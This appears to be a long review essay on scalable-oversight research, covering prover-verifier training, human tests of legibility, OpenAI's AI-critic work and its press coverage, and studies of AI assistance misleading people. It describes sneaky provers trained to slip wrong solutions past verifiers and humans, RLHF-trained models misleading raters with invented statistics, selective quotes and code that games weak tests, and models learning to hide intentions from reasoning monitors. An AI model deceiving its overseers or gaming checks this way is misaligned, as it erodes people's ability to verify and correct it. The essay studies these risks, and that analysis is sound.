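In the game of Anil and colleagues, the prover sends one message and the verifier must never accept a false claim. This limits the game to problems in the class NP, where every "yes" answer has a fairly short proof that can be checked quickly. A worked solution to a school maths problem is roughly a proof of this kind. If the verifier can ask questions over several rounds and tolerate a small risk of error, one prover is enough for every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Two provers that can't communicate extend the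 range further, to the class NEXP, because the verifier can check their answers against each other.

Questions help the verifier because the prover can't prepare for them. Suppose a prover claims two networks of points and lines have the same structure. The verifier can pick a random point in one and ask for its counterpart in the other. A prover that keeps finding suitable counterparts is probably telling the truth. A verifier that only receives a message can't ask these questions.

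Hammond and Adam-Day also found a weakness in the original game when some errors are allowed. Its objectives average over problems, so if one problem is very common and its answer is "yes", the verifier can do well by accepting almost everything. The game can then end with a verifier that is easy to fool on rarer problems, even though a reliable protocol exists. Kirchner and colleagues also average over problems, so when perfect judgment is impossible, their verifier could likewise do well on common problems while being easy to fool on rarer ones.

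The proposed remedy is to score both players on the worst case. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that the equilibria of this revised game correspond to valid proof systems when the verifier moves first. But training for the worst case is hard because the training data may not contain it. Their experiments used simpler methods.

In the more realistic of these experiments, GPT-4o acted as the prover and GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, which had to decide whether a Python program met its specification or contained a subtle inserted bug. After eight rounds of training, all the protocols were modestly more accurate than a verifier trained alone, and the multi-round protocols with one or two provers gained the most, about 11%. However, the verifier trained alone became much more accurate when the researchers corrected some of its guesses during training, so part of the advantage may have come from a weak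 baseline. Hammond and Adam-Day warn that their methods lack the strong guarantees of the theory behind them and are far from ready to enforce safety in complex applications. They also point out that these games train a powerful model to mislead a weaker one, a skill that could carry over to misleading people.

More recent theory deals with tasks that depend on human judgment, which a proof system can consult but not inspect. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) explain in *How to Avoid Debate* why no protocol with a single prover can work efficiently for all such tasks. If a result depends on a thousand judgments all being right, the verifier must check all thousand. But efficient protocols exist for "robust" tasks, where the result stays the same even if a small share of the judgments are wrong. If a false result would require more than 5% of the judgments to be wrong, a verifier that checks 60 of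 them at random will find an error in a false result at least 95% of the time.

This is a serious restriction. Chen, Kalai and Xi give the example of a long legal contract in which people must judge every passage. But a single bad clause can ruin a contract, and a random sample could easily miss it. They suggest making tasks more robust by rephrasing questions or taking a majority vote among several people. That would correct occasional slips, but not mistakes that most people share.

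Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, made such checks less work by letting the verifier control the computer on which the prover runs. After each question, the verifier restores the prover to an earlier saved state, so the prover can't use previous questions to adapt its answers. In a test with a simple image classifier in place of human judgment, the verifier needed a median of about 76 judgments, even though the largest computation involved 67 million. The guarantee fails if the prover can keep notes where the verifier doesn't reset them. It also assumes that the verifier can get a reliable answer to each small question it asks, so a task beyond human ability would first have to be broken into judgments that people can make.

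## Whether text that a small model can check is easier for people to check

Training a model to write solutions that a small verifier could check did not guarantee that people would find them easier to check, so Kirchner and colleagues tested this separately with contractors.

### How the contractors judged solutions

In the main test, 75 contractors judged solutions to school maths problems, with 45 seconds for each. The solutions came from the model before training, from the helpful prover at the end of each round, and from a prover trained only to get the right answer. Contractors had to decide, without a calculator or scratch paper, whether the whole solution was valid. The team told them to overlook clumsy language and to guess if they ran out of time.

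One sample problem asks for the total weight of a container holding a pink frog and four other animals. The solution includes the phrase "the pink frog is a green toad", meaning that they weigh the same, and later adds six numbers one pair at a time. Its answer of 260 pounds is correct. Most adults could confirm this in a few minutes, so the time limit made the task hard.

Each contractor saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from each model, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Contractors worked for at most four hours and never learned whether their judgments were right. The team excluded four people who did no better than chance, and collected 15,983 judgments.

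Several of the claims about people rest on an earlier pilot that Kirchner and colleagues call "potentially flawed". Its contractors saw the rounds in order, so practice or tiredness could have changed the results.

| | Main test | Pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors | 75, four of them excluded | 10 |
| Time limit | 45 seconds | 1 minute |
| How contractors received solutions | At random | Round by round, over a month |
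| Sources of the solutions | Starting model, prover trained only for correctness, helpful prover | Sneaky prover, prover rewarded only for convincing the verifier, helpful prover with a verifier as large as itself |

### Right answers in unreadable text

The prover trained only for correctness became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways. Late in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible, even when the answer was right. After 8,000 training steps, accuracy dropped sharply because solutions hit the length limit.

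Contractors were slower and less accurate when judging solutions from steps 3,000 and 7,000 than when judging the starting model's solutions. According to OpenAI's announcement, they made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimised solutions. The researchers show the accuracies only in charts, and the main chart covers human accuracy from about 65% to 85%, so the error rate probably rose from 15–20% to around 30%. Accuracy fell most on problems that the model often got wrong, which is where people most need to be able to check its solutions.

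Two features of the test may exaggerate this effect. Contractors judged the reasoning, but the team classed solutions as correct or incorrect by their final answers. A contractor who rejected an unintelligible solution with the right answer was therefore counted as wrong, although rejecting it seems reasonable. The team also left out problems for which a model's sampled solutions were all correct or all incorrect, about a third in each round. A more accurate model solves more of the easy problems every time, so its remaining solutions may have come from harder ones. Still, the late solutions are clearly harder to follow than the early ones.

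### Helpful and sneaky solutions over the rounds

Contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly in later rounds of training than in early ones. But the early rounds had made the solutions harder to check than the starting model's, and the later rounds only reversed that loss. The starting model's text was probably easy to follow because the model had learned from maths solutions written by people. By the last round, the prover was much more accurate than the starting model, and its solutions were about as legible.

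The style did change. The starting model solves the problem about Shawna's father in two short sentences, one for each multiplication. After five rounds, the prover's solution introduces each step before carrying it out, and its first step is to calculate Aliya's age, which the problem already gives. A reader has more text to read, but can compare each step with one sentence of the problem.

In the pilot, contractors caught a fairly high share of the sneaky prover's wrong solutions at first, but this share fell over the rounds. Tiredness could have caused the decline, because contractors saw the last rounds at the end of the month. The later flaws are also subtler, though, which suggests that at least part of the decline happened because the flaws were harder to spot. The size of that part is unknown.

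Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that wrong solutions that were harder for the small verifier to catch were also harder for people. This result supports using the verifier in place of people. But the verifier learned from the sneaky solutions after each round, while the contractors never found out which ones had fooled them. The training that made the verifier harder to fool may therefore have made wrong solutions more convincing to people. In normal use people would see only the helpful role, but the same network has also learned the sneaky one.

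The pilot also included solutions from the version of the training without roles, in which the prover's only reward was the verifier's score. The verifier generally became harder to fool in this version too, but contractors were not significantly more accurate in later rounds. If that result is reliable, a better verifier isn't enough to help people. But a pilot with ten contractors could easily have missed a modest improvement. The team did not run a human test of the reward rule that put the prover's role first.

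As a result, it isn't clear how much the contest between helpful and sneaky roles contributed to legibility for people. Simpler methods might also have kept the text readable. Kirchner and colleagues could have stopped training for correctness earlier, when the prover was less accurate but more legible. They acknowledge this, but write that they know of no principled way to choose when to stop. They could also have increased the prover's penalty for departing from the starting model's style, which was small and the same for every method.

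### The legibility tax

Kirchner and colleagues use the term "legibility tax" for the accuracy a model loses when it is trained for legibility. According to OpenAI's announcement, their method improved accuracy half as much as training for correctness alone. Kim and Lee put the final accuracies at 60% with legibility training and 80% with training for correctness alone, which would mean that the starting model solved about 40% of the problems and that the tax was about 20 percentage points.

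Some of this loss may be avoidable. The prover had to use the same text to work out the answer and to justify it, and the text that works best for one purpose may work poorly for the other. The helpful role also became less accurate at the end of each round, possibly because it shared a network with the sneaky role. Kirchner and colleagues think their estimate of the tax may be too pessimistic.

They suggest the division of work that Kim and Lee later adopted, in which one model solves the problem and a translator rewrites the finished solution. This may also be safer, because training a model to make its reasoning look good could teach it to hide its intentions, whereas a translator doesn't change the original reasoning.

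Kim and Lee tested a translator in February 2026. They used Llama 2, an older open model with 7 billion parameters, as the solver and the translator, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters as the verifier. They also trained a prover with a method similar to OpenAI's.

| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 school maths problems |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Prover from the ordinary game | 22.3% |
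| Solver trained only for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by translator | 56.9% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so almost no accuracy was lost, largely because the translator loses reward whenever it changes the answer. The comparison with the ordinary game is also uneven, because the translator could read the solver's reasoning before it wrote, while the ordinary prover had to write a checkable solution straight away. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this difference may be another main cause of the ordinary prover's low accuracy.

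Kim and Lee did no human study, so they don't show whether the translations are easier for people to check. They observed that the translations generally became shorter and more structured over the rounds. In a preliminary experiment with a verifier a third of the size, they saw little improvement.

A translator also has to keep the solver's answer when it is wrong, as it was in 43% of the test problems. In Kim and Lee's theoretical version of the game, the translator then earns more reward the more it convinces the verifier that the wrong answer is right. They softened this in training by reducing the reward for a wrong answer as its score rose further above average. But in use, the translator has no answer key to show that the solver is wrong. And because it only has to preserve the answer, it could replace the solver's faulty step with a different argument and hide the mistake from the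 reader.

### Whether people can follow the reasoning of newer models

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the human tests, either on school maths or on harder problems. But several studies from 2025 and 2026 examine whether people can follow the text that reasoning models write before they answer. Developers train these models mainly by rewarding correct final answers, much as researchers trained the prover whose solutions became unintelligible.

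A model's reasoning text can run to thousands of tokens (words or parts of words). *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* says it is unknown how users could follow so much reasoning and find the errors in it. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, 100 people rated several kinds of reasoning text. They gave the unedited reasoning of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open model, the lowest score for interpretability, 3.39 out of 5, and rated the mental effort it required at 4.59 out of 5. Yet this text was the most useful for training other models, so greater accuracy again came with lower readability.

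Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, found a similar but weaker pattern with small models as the readers. They gave a small model the first part of a stronger model's reasoning and recorded whether it could finish the problem. Across 12 open models and about 84,000 pieces of reasoning, more accurate models tended to write less helpful reasoning, with a correlation of −0.39. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate but ranked 11th for helpfulness. Kimi K2 Thinking was among the exceptions, tying for third in accuracy and ranking first for helpfulness. Roytburg and colleagues also found that reward models' scores barely reflected this kind of legibility.

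Reading an AI's reasoning doesn't always help people. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) had 559 people use an AI's answers to solve ten logic problems like those in law-school admission tests. Showing a summary of the AI's reasoning made people trust the AI more but didn't improve their results. Showing the full reasoning of an open model made their results worse. The participants were solving problems instead of looking for errors, so this is only indirect evidence about checking.

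People did much better at finding errors in short solutions. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people GPT-5's solutions, which averaged about four steps, in six formats. Some solutions contained one planted error. With plain step-by-step text, participants located 95.5% of the errors and reported errors in 7.7% of the correct solutions. With the most popular format, which set out a plan before carrying it out, they located only 57.1% of the errors and reported errors in 19.2% of the correct solutions.

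These percentages come from very few judgments, because each participant checked only one solution in each format. The false-alarm rates would fit two out of 26 and five out of 26, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The difference in located errors is more convincing. But Lim and colleagues used only problems that GPT-5 had solved correctly in all six formats, 27 of the 140 they considered, so the study provides little evidence about difficult work.

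*Graphionale* (2026) also found that people misjudge which format helps them. On verbal problems, presenting a model's reasoning as a diagram made participants' confidence a better guide to their accuracy, but they found the diagrams more demanding and less satisfying. On visual problems, the diagrams made confidence a worse guide, but participants found them more engaging and helpful. A model trained on people's opinions about clarity could therefore learn to write text that only feels easy to check. Kirchner and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring whether contractors' judgments were correct.

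Readable reasoning may also mislead people about how a model reached its answer. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) asked people which earlier step in a model's reasoning had influenced a later one. The participants were right 29.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a study of open models in which 30–60% of the reasoning steps had very little effect on the answer.

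This matters less for legibility as Kirchner and colleagues define it, because a reader can check a mathematical argument without knowing how its author found it. But an argument written to be checkable might not reveal what the model was actually doing, which people may also need to know.

### A small model in place of a person

The main argument for using a small model in place of a person is that their results mostly changed in the same direction over the rounds. But the evidence about sneaky solutions comes from the pilot, and all the evidence is from one kind of problem.

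Unlike a person, a small model doesn't get tired or bored. In the experiments by Roytburg and colleagues, longer reasoning was generally more helpful to small models, with a correlation of 0.68. Three of the four most helpful models wrote about 3,800 to 4,800 tokens per problem, and 16–31% of their steps closely repeated an earlier one. Most people would need more than ten minutes to read that much. Roytburg and colleagues didn't test legibility for people, and they acknowledge that it may differ from legibility for models.

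*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* similarly argues, from a theoretical model, that a check can take little computation and still be hard for a person. In the model, a person's reliability depends on their effort, their expertise and how demanding each check is, and the number of checks is limited to allow for fatigue. Each extra check makes a false claim less likely to get through, but it also leaves less effort for the others and adds another chance of rejecting a true claim by mistake. Breaking an argument into small steps therefore helps only if each step becomes much easier to check. If the verifier doesn't tire, a solution with fewer steps has no such advantage.

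The verifier's size is another problem. Training with a verifier as large as the prover produced solutions that were hard to read, so a solution that some model can check isn't necessarily easy for people to check. Developers would need to test with people to find out which size works, and repeat the tests as provers improve. They can do this for school maths, where they can use an answer key to see whether people judged correctly.

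The contractors also knew enough maths to check every solution, so they lacked only time. Clearer writing can save time, but it may not make up for missing knowledge. Roytburg and colleagues found that small models were better at spotting wrong answers in maths when the reasoning came from models whose text was more helpful. On graduate-level science questions, this link disappeared once they accounted for length. They suggest that the small models didn't know the facts needed to check the reasoning. People without a science degree might have the same difficulty. An experiment could test this by giving them unlimited time to check solutions from models trained with and without a verifier.

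## What OpenAI said the results showed

OpenAI announced each experiment in a short post on its website. In all three posts, it linked results on short or easy tasks to the supervision of far more capable systems, but also stated limits that weaken the link. OpenAI or the press often left out those limits when repeating the results.

### An easy task in a plan for hard ones

In *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws*, OpenAI wrote that raters with the critic's help found 50% more flaws in model-written summaries. That figure counts the critiques that raters chose to list, and the team had no answer key to show which were valid. The post's other main figure counts flaws known to be real because they were planted, and the share of these that raters found rose from 27% to 45% with help.

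OpenAI called this kind of assistance "an important pillar of our alignment strategy", where alignment means making AI systems follow human intent. In the long run it wanted assistants that people could trust with "all of the cognitive labor needed for evaluation", so people could concentrate on communicating their preferences. The team's experiments were very different, because the raters read the texts themselves and decided which critiques to accept. If assistants did all the work, nobody would check the critiques, so people would need some other reason to trust them.

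OpenAI presented this as a distant aim. It also stated the main limitation, that summarisation isn't difficult for people, and said that finding the limits of AI-assisted evaluation would take much harder tasks.

Two months later, *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) set out OpenAI's strategy. It had three parts: training AI systems with human feedback, training them to help people evaluate AI, and training them to do alignment research. The summary critic was one of the examples for the second part, along with a model that summarised books chapter by chapter and one that supported its answers with quotes from the web. OpenAI introduced all three as help with tasks "too difficult for humans to evaluate directly", though in June it had said that the summaries were not too difficult for people to evaluate directly. In August it listed several limitations of its strategy, but didn't include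 the ease of the summarisation task.

The third pillar depended on the second. OpenAI expected people to write less alignment research and spend more time reviewing research by AI systems. It believed that evaluating such research is "substantially easier than producing it", especially with AI help. None of the three experiments tested this belief on research. OpenAI warned that AI assistance could amplify subtle biases in the assistant, and that even the least capable models able to help with alignment research might be too dangerous if they weren't properly aligned.

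### "60% of the time"

OpenAI opened its CriticGPT announcement by saying that people who review code with CriticGPT's help "outperform those without help 60% of the time". It later explained that a second trainer had preferred the assisted person's critique to the unassisted person's more than 60% of the time. If the help had made no difference, the figure would have been 50%, so CriticGPT changed the outcome of roughly ten comparisons in every hundred.

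OpenAI also wrote that people working with CriticGPT produced more comprehensive critiques than people alone, and fewer hallucinated bugs than the model alone. Both statements are accurate, but each compares the team with whichever did worse on that measure. The team's critiques were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own, and they contained more false alarms than those of people working alone. The announcement includes a chart showing all three groups, but it leaves out a test that is closer to what RLHF raters do. In that test, contractors tried to pick the working one of two programs, and critiques made no significant difference.

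The announcement ends with four limitations. ChatGPT's answers were short, false alarms sometimes led trainers to make mistakes, and the work focused on errors that can be pointed out in one place. The fourth matters most for superhuman output: on very complex tasks, experts may misjudge an answer even with a model's help. At the start of the announcement, OpenAI described the work as a step towards evaluating the outputs of advanced AI systems. The limitations don't contradict that description, but the experiment didn't show how far the work was from that goal.

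### How the press reported the figure

*CriticGPT*, an article in the German technology publication heise online, says that people who use both models for coding perform 60 percent better than people who use only ChatGPT. This changes both the number and the task that OpenAI reported. With a 60% improvement, a reviewer who normally finds five bugs would find eight, whereas OpenAI's figure could reflect a much smaller difference that trainers noticed fairly often. The participants were also reviewing code, not writing it. The article does report the limitations OpenAI gave, including the one about very complex answers.

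The Tom's Guide article *AI is better at fixing itself than with human help* repeats OpenAI's opening claim almost word for word, but its headline is wrong. CriticGPT wrote critiques and didn't fix anything, and OpenAI's claim was about people who had AI help. The article also attributes to OpenAI a claim that isn't in the announcement, that users can now be more confident in the chatbot's code.

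The Decoder's *CriticGPT* stays closer to the source, reporting "better assessments" in 60 percent of cases. Its headline adds that OpenAI sees AI critics as the key to safely aligning more intelligent systems. The researchers' own phrase, quoted at the end of the article, was "a promising start".

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s CriticGPT uses generative AI to spot errors in generative AI’s outputs* (2024) mixes up two comparisons. It correctly reports that trainers preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, but attributes this partly to CriticGPT having fewer nitpicks and false alarms. OpenAI had given that explanation for CriticGPT's advantage over ChatGPT. People working alone had fewer of both than CriticGPT. The article also reports that CriticGPT found errors in 24% of the training data that raters had called flawless, but that figure applied only to answers in which CriticGPT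 had reported a problem.

Reporters who read past the first paragraph could get the main figure right. In *OpenAI Unveils CriticGPT*, Maginative correctly reported that reviewers chose the team's critique over a lone person's in 60% of comparisons. But Maginative also wrote that teams write better reviews than either people or AI alone, and the raters' preferences don't support the comparison with AI alone.

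The journalists were responsible for the worst errors, but OpenAI made those errors easier to make by using the word "outperform" several paragraphs before explaining the measure.

### School maths and superintelligence

OpenAI wrote in the subtitle of its prover-verifier announcement that the training made text easier for people to evaluate. This is true compared with text from the prover trained only for correctness, but the final solutions were about as legible as the starting model's. Later in the announcement, OpenAI wrote more precisely that the method maintained people's ability to assess solutions.

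OpenAI's remark that the sneaky prover's wrong solutions "initially confuse human evaluators" is harder to defend, because it suggests that people later learned to spot them. The small verifier did learn to spot them, but the contractors in the pilot study caught fewer in later rounds.

The method needs fewer human judgments because a small model judges legibility instead. In its most ambitious claim, near the end, OpenAI called this "particularly relevant to the alignment of future superintelligent AI systems", where the goal is to align AI "without direct human oversight". The experiment removed people from only one part of the process, since the team still needed contractors to find out whether the text had become easier for people to check. Immediately after this claim, OpenAI acknowledged that the work used one dataset and still required ground truth labels, but it didn't add that such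 labels would often be missing for superintelligent systems.

This aim also differs from that of the critics, which were meant to improve human oversight. A system that operates without direct oversight has to be right when nobody is checking, which the experiment didn't test.

The researchers made similar points in interviews. Yining Chen, a lead author, told VentureBeat (2024) that the method "has potential to align future models that are more intelligent than humans". Jan Hendrik Kirchner said that it might become very tricky for people to judge reliably whether such a model's answer is correct.

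### The programme behind the 2024 papers

Between the first experiment and the other two, AI-assisted evaluation became part of a much larger programme. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team under Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who had worked on the 2022 critics. The team aimed to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had already secured.

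OpenAI said it had no solution for controlling superintelligent AI. It wrote that RLHF would not scale to superintelligence because the method relies on people's ability to supervise AI. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and use vast amounts of computing power to scale up its work. AI systems that help evaluate other AI systems would supply the training signal on tasks too difficult for people to judge. The plan also included an automated search for bad behaviour and tests on models the team had deliberately misaligned, neither of which depended on critics.

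OpenAI's leaders had adopted the same idea. The company's *Planning for AGI and beyond* set out a plan to use AI "in the shorter term" to help people evaluate the outputs of more complex models, and in the longer term to help invent better alignment techniques.

The team lasted less than a year. Quartz reported that Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and that OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its work to other research groups. Leike said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI published the CriticGPT paper in June and the prover-verifier paper in July, and neither announcement mentioned the end of the team. In August, Fortune (2024) named Kirchner and Jeffrey Wu, a lead author of the 2022 paper, among the researchers who had left. None of this affects the experimental results, but OpenAI said in the CriticGPT announcement that it was "planning to scale this work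 further" without mentioning that the programme had lost its leaders.

The promise of computing power also became less specific. Fortune (2024) reported in May that OpenAI had never fulfilled it. That summer, a group of US senators asked in a letter whether the company would honour it (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024). OpenAI replied that it would continue to allocate 20% of its computing resources to "safety-related research" over multiple years, according to NDTV (2024). The original promise was for research on aligning superintelligence, a much narrower category.

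### Early results or false reassurance

OpenAI's 2025 *How we think about safety and alignment* still cited the critics as an example of safety methods that become more effective as models become more capable. The company wrote that it had "demonstrated that AI-written critiques augment humans' ability to notice flaws". It didn't repeat that the summaries were easy to judge or that the programs were short, but it did write that using increased intelligence to align superintelligence is "not yet proven".

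All this can be read as ordinary research communication, in which scientists explain why an early result might matter, list its limits and describe what they hope to do next. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a professor at MIT, told Wired in remarks quoted by MIT News that the CriticGPT work might be "a stepping stone" towards more effective feedback in the long run. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, strongly disagreed with several assumptions in the 2025 statement but praised its clarity and detail, and asked other companies to publish something similar.

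Mowshowitz agreed that alignment methods must improve as AI does, but asked which ones will. A technique may work better with each slightly stronger model and still fail at some higher level of ability. He also worried that when one system helps to supervise the next, people can at best preserve their understanding, and may lose some of it at each step. The three experiments can't settle this, because none of them used an assisted rater's judgments to train a second system.

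MIRI's *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* (2025) argues that OpenAI gave false reassurance. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that warns about extinction from advanced AI, though the essay gives only its author's views. The author objects that OpenAI presented the 2022 result as a method that scales, although the company had announced in 2023 that its techniques would not scale to superintelligence. This objection is partly mistaken, because the 2023 announcement was about techniques that depend on people's own ability to supervise AI, and OpenAI listed AI-assisted evaluation as part of the remedy.

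The essay's wider argument is stronger. OpenAI believes its technology could be catastrophic, so the author thinks the company must show that its plan will work and shouldn't expect critics to show that it will fail. The author compares OpenAI's appeals to uncertainty with a 1954 advertisement in which the tobacco industry questioned the link between smoking and cancer. That comparison is too harsh for the three announcements, since OpenAI disclosed the main weaknesses of its evidence in them. The complaint fits the strategy documents better, because OpenAI cited the 2022 result in them without mentioning its most important limitation.

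It is less clear whether policymakers were falsely reassured. The senators asked about computing power, and their letter doesn't show that anyone in government relied on these experiments. William Saunders (2024), a lead author of the 2022 paper, told the US Senate in written testimony that he had resigned because he no longer trusted OpenAI to make responsible decisions on its own about AGI (AI that is generally smarter than people). He supported independent oversight and compulsory transparency.

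OpenAI has since shifted its emphasis to monitoring the reasoning that models write before they answer. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), the company's chief scientist, describes this as its main bet for checking alignment. He writes that OpenAI can rely on it less and less, partly because newer models can do more without written reasoning. He thinks no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. The essay mentions neither critics that assist people nor prover-verifier training.

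Monitoring also conflicts with the 2024 form of legibility training. Monitoring works best if developers don't reward or punish the reasoning text, since doing so might teach a model to hide its aims. But in the prover-verifier experiment, the team trained the reasoning itself to satisfy a verifier. A developer who follows OpenAI's present rule could train only the final explanation to be easy to check.

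## When assistance leads people to accept wrong answers

A rater can become more accurate with AI help simply by agreeing with the AI. If a model gets 75% of questions right, a person who always agrees with it also scores 75%. To do better, the person has to know when to disagree. Ratings from someone who always agrees also can't help correct the model's mistakes in training.

On questions with two possible answers, the standard is easy to calculate. Let p be the share of questions the model gets right, r the share of its right answers that a person rejects, and w the share of its wrong answers that the person rejects. Then:

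accuracy = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)w

This is higher than p only if w/r is greater than p/(1 − p). If a model is right 75% of the time, a person must be more than three times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. The ratio must exceed nine for a model that is right 90% of the time, and nineteen at 95%. So as models get better, people must also get better at telling right answers from wrong ones to improve on the model's accuracy.

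### Two experiments with a model that is usually right

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, ran two experiments with this baseline. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language, and most participants couldn't answer them from their own knowledge. Each question had two possible answers, and the model was right on exactly 75% of them. Participants knew the model was usually but not always right.

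In the first study, 192 people recruited online answered four questions each, chatted with GPT-3.5 about them, and then answered again. They couldn't consult other sources. The instructions suggested tactics that participants in Bowman and colleagues' experiment had found useful, such as restarting the conversation to see whether the model contradicted itself. Half of the 192 people also read the model's arguments for both possible answers before chatting.

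The second study gave people more time and access to the web. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each, for $17.50 per question. They read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then did about 20 minutes of online research. Half also received a list of questions that GPT-4 suggested they look into. One task was to choose the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." GPT-4's first suggestion was to look up *klaku*, the word for crying in the translation it had chosen. Another ten people researched the same questions without any AI help.

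| Correct answers | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 75% | 75% |
| People without AI | 55%, from their own knowledge | 73%, after online research |
| People with the AI | 69% | 74% |
| People with the AI and extra help | 73%, with arguments for both answers | 73%, with suggested research questions |

In the first study, people became much more accurate after chatting with the model, but their overall score of 71% was still significantly below the 75% they would have scored by always agreeing with it. Each participant saw one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 of the 192 participants (37.5%) answered it correctly. Given their overall score, they must have rejected about 18% of the model's right answers. They were therefore about twice as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one, but they needed to be three times as likely to match the 75%.

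Even some of those 72 successes owed little to the participants' judgment. In 20, GPT-3.5 supported the correct answer during the chat, although it had answered wrongly when the researchers first asked it. In 40 others, participants got the model to contradict itself or worked out the answer from facts it gave them. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions won't work on a model that is consistently wrong or good at deceiving people.

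Participants who had read arguments for both answers moved less towards the model's answer. They were also more accurate when the model was wrong, but the researchers hadn't planned that analysis, so the result is only suggestive. They were 4 points more accurate overall, which wasn't a statistically significant difference.

In the second study, the suggested research questions didn't help. Among the first 67 participants to finish, those who received them did slightly worse than those who didn't (72% against 74%). The difference disappeared among the remaining 39, who earned a $15 bonus for most of their correct answers. The suggestions may have been poor, since experts thought only about 40% of them would help a non-expert.

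The ten people without AI did about as well as everyone else. Two of them scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers, though two others scored 50% and 58%. With such a small and varied group, their average is uncertain. Still, people in the main study had two sources of information, each right about three quarters of the time, and did no better than with either one alone.

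Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after researching it online, even when it was wrong and even when they could earn a bonus for being right. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. Participants may have become more confident whenever they confirmed one of GPT-4's claims, but a wrong answer can contain many true claims. For instance, both Lojban translations begin with the words for "At the funeral, I", so confirming what those words mean gives no reason to prefer either translation.

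Participants may also have shown automation bias, which means assuming that a machine's solution is correct and paying too little attention to evidence against it. But rising confidence in wrong answers doesn't prove either bias, because a question that misled GPT-4 might also mislead a careful researcher who hadn't seen its answer.

If bias is the explanation, hiding the model's answer may not prevent it. Recchia and colleagues point out that evaluators can often guess what a model would say. Someone judging whether a highly capable model is telling the truth about its goals may start out inclined to believe it.

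### What people already know

These results seem to conflict with those of Bowman and colleagues, whose participants beat their AI assistant by about 10 percentage points. Recchia and colleagues therefore reanalysed the conversations from that earlier study. On the exam questions, participants sent the assistant an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8.

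Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the assistant's answers to the rest. If they had succeeded by cross-examining the assistant, longer conversations should have helped.

Suppose a participant knows the answers to 20 out of 100 questions, and the model gets 70% right whether or not the participant knows the answer. The participant answers those 20 correctly and copies the model's answers to the other 80, of which 56 are right. The team scores 76, 6 points more than the model alone, although the participant hasn't evaluated any of the model's answers. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the same strategy gives 96, a gain of only 1 point. The advantage disappears once the model correctly answers every question the participant can.

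The evidence that participants' prior knowledge explains the gain on exam questions is indirect. People probably talk longer about questions they find difficult, which they would get wrong more often anyway. On the questions about long stories, the number of messages had no clear relationship with accuracy, so prior knowledge is a less plausible explanation there. Participants may have contributed their reading skill instead. Still, the possibility that prior knowledge explains the gain on exam questions is a good reason not to treat that gain as evidence that people can evaluate answers they don't already know.

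### Models trained to win approval

Nobody had trained the models in these experiments to persuade the participants, but RLHF could unintentionally train models to persuade people. Wen and colleagues found that people accepted more wrong answers from a model after it was trained with RLHF, and they also looked at how those answers had changed.

On the reading questions, people could often spot the original model's wrong answers because it argued first for one choice and then for the other. After RLHF, the model argued more consistently and supported its arguments with invented statistics or selective quotations. This made its wrong answers harder to catch by looking for contradictions, the method that had worked for some of Recchia's participants.

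After RLHF, the wrong programs were harder to read, so reviewers relied more on running tests. But they wrote only a few simple tests, and some wrong programs passed them all. Training had rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests in a larger set, which made the reward similar to a hurried reviewer's judgment. Reviewers spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF, so lack of effort doesn't explain why they were fooled.

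The realism of the programming experiment is also in doubt, like that of the reading task. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the training setup cut off roughly a third of the programming problems and limited the model's output to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. The original team replied in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They argued that such cuts are common in practice, and said they had withheld the stories from the reward model to imitate raters who have no time to check a long text.

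The experiment by Wen and colleagues can reasonably be defended as a study of poor supervision. When they rewarded the model for being correct, its wrong answers misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused most of the problem.

### Showing people the evidence without the verdict

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets the goal that, with well-designed help, a person and an AI together should outperform either one alone, which is stricter than beating unaided raters. It also warns that a rater who reads a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), another Google DeepMind study, met the goal on a fact-checking task.

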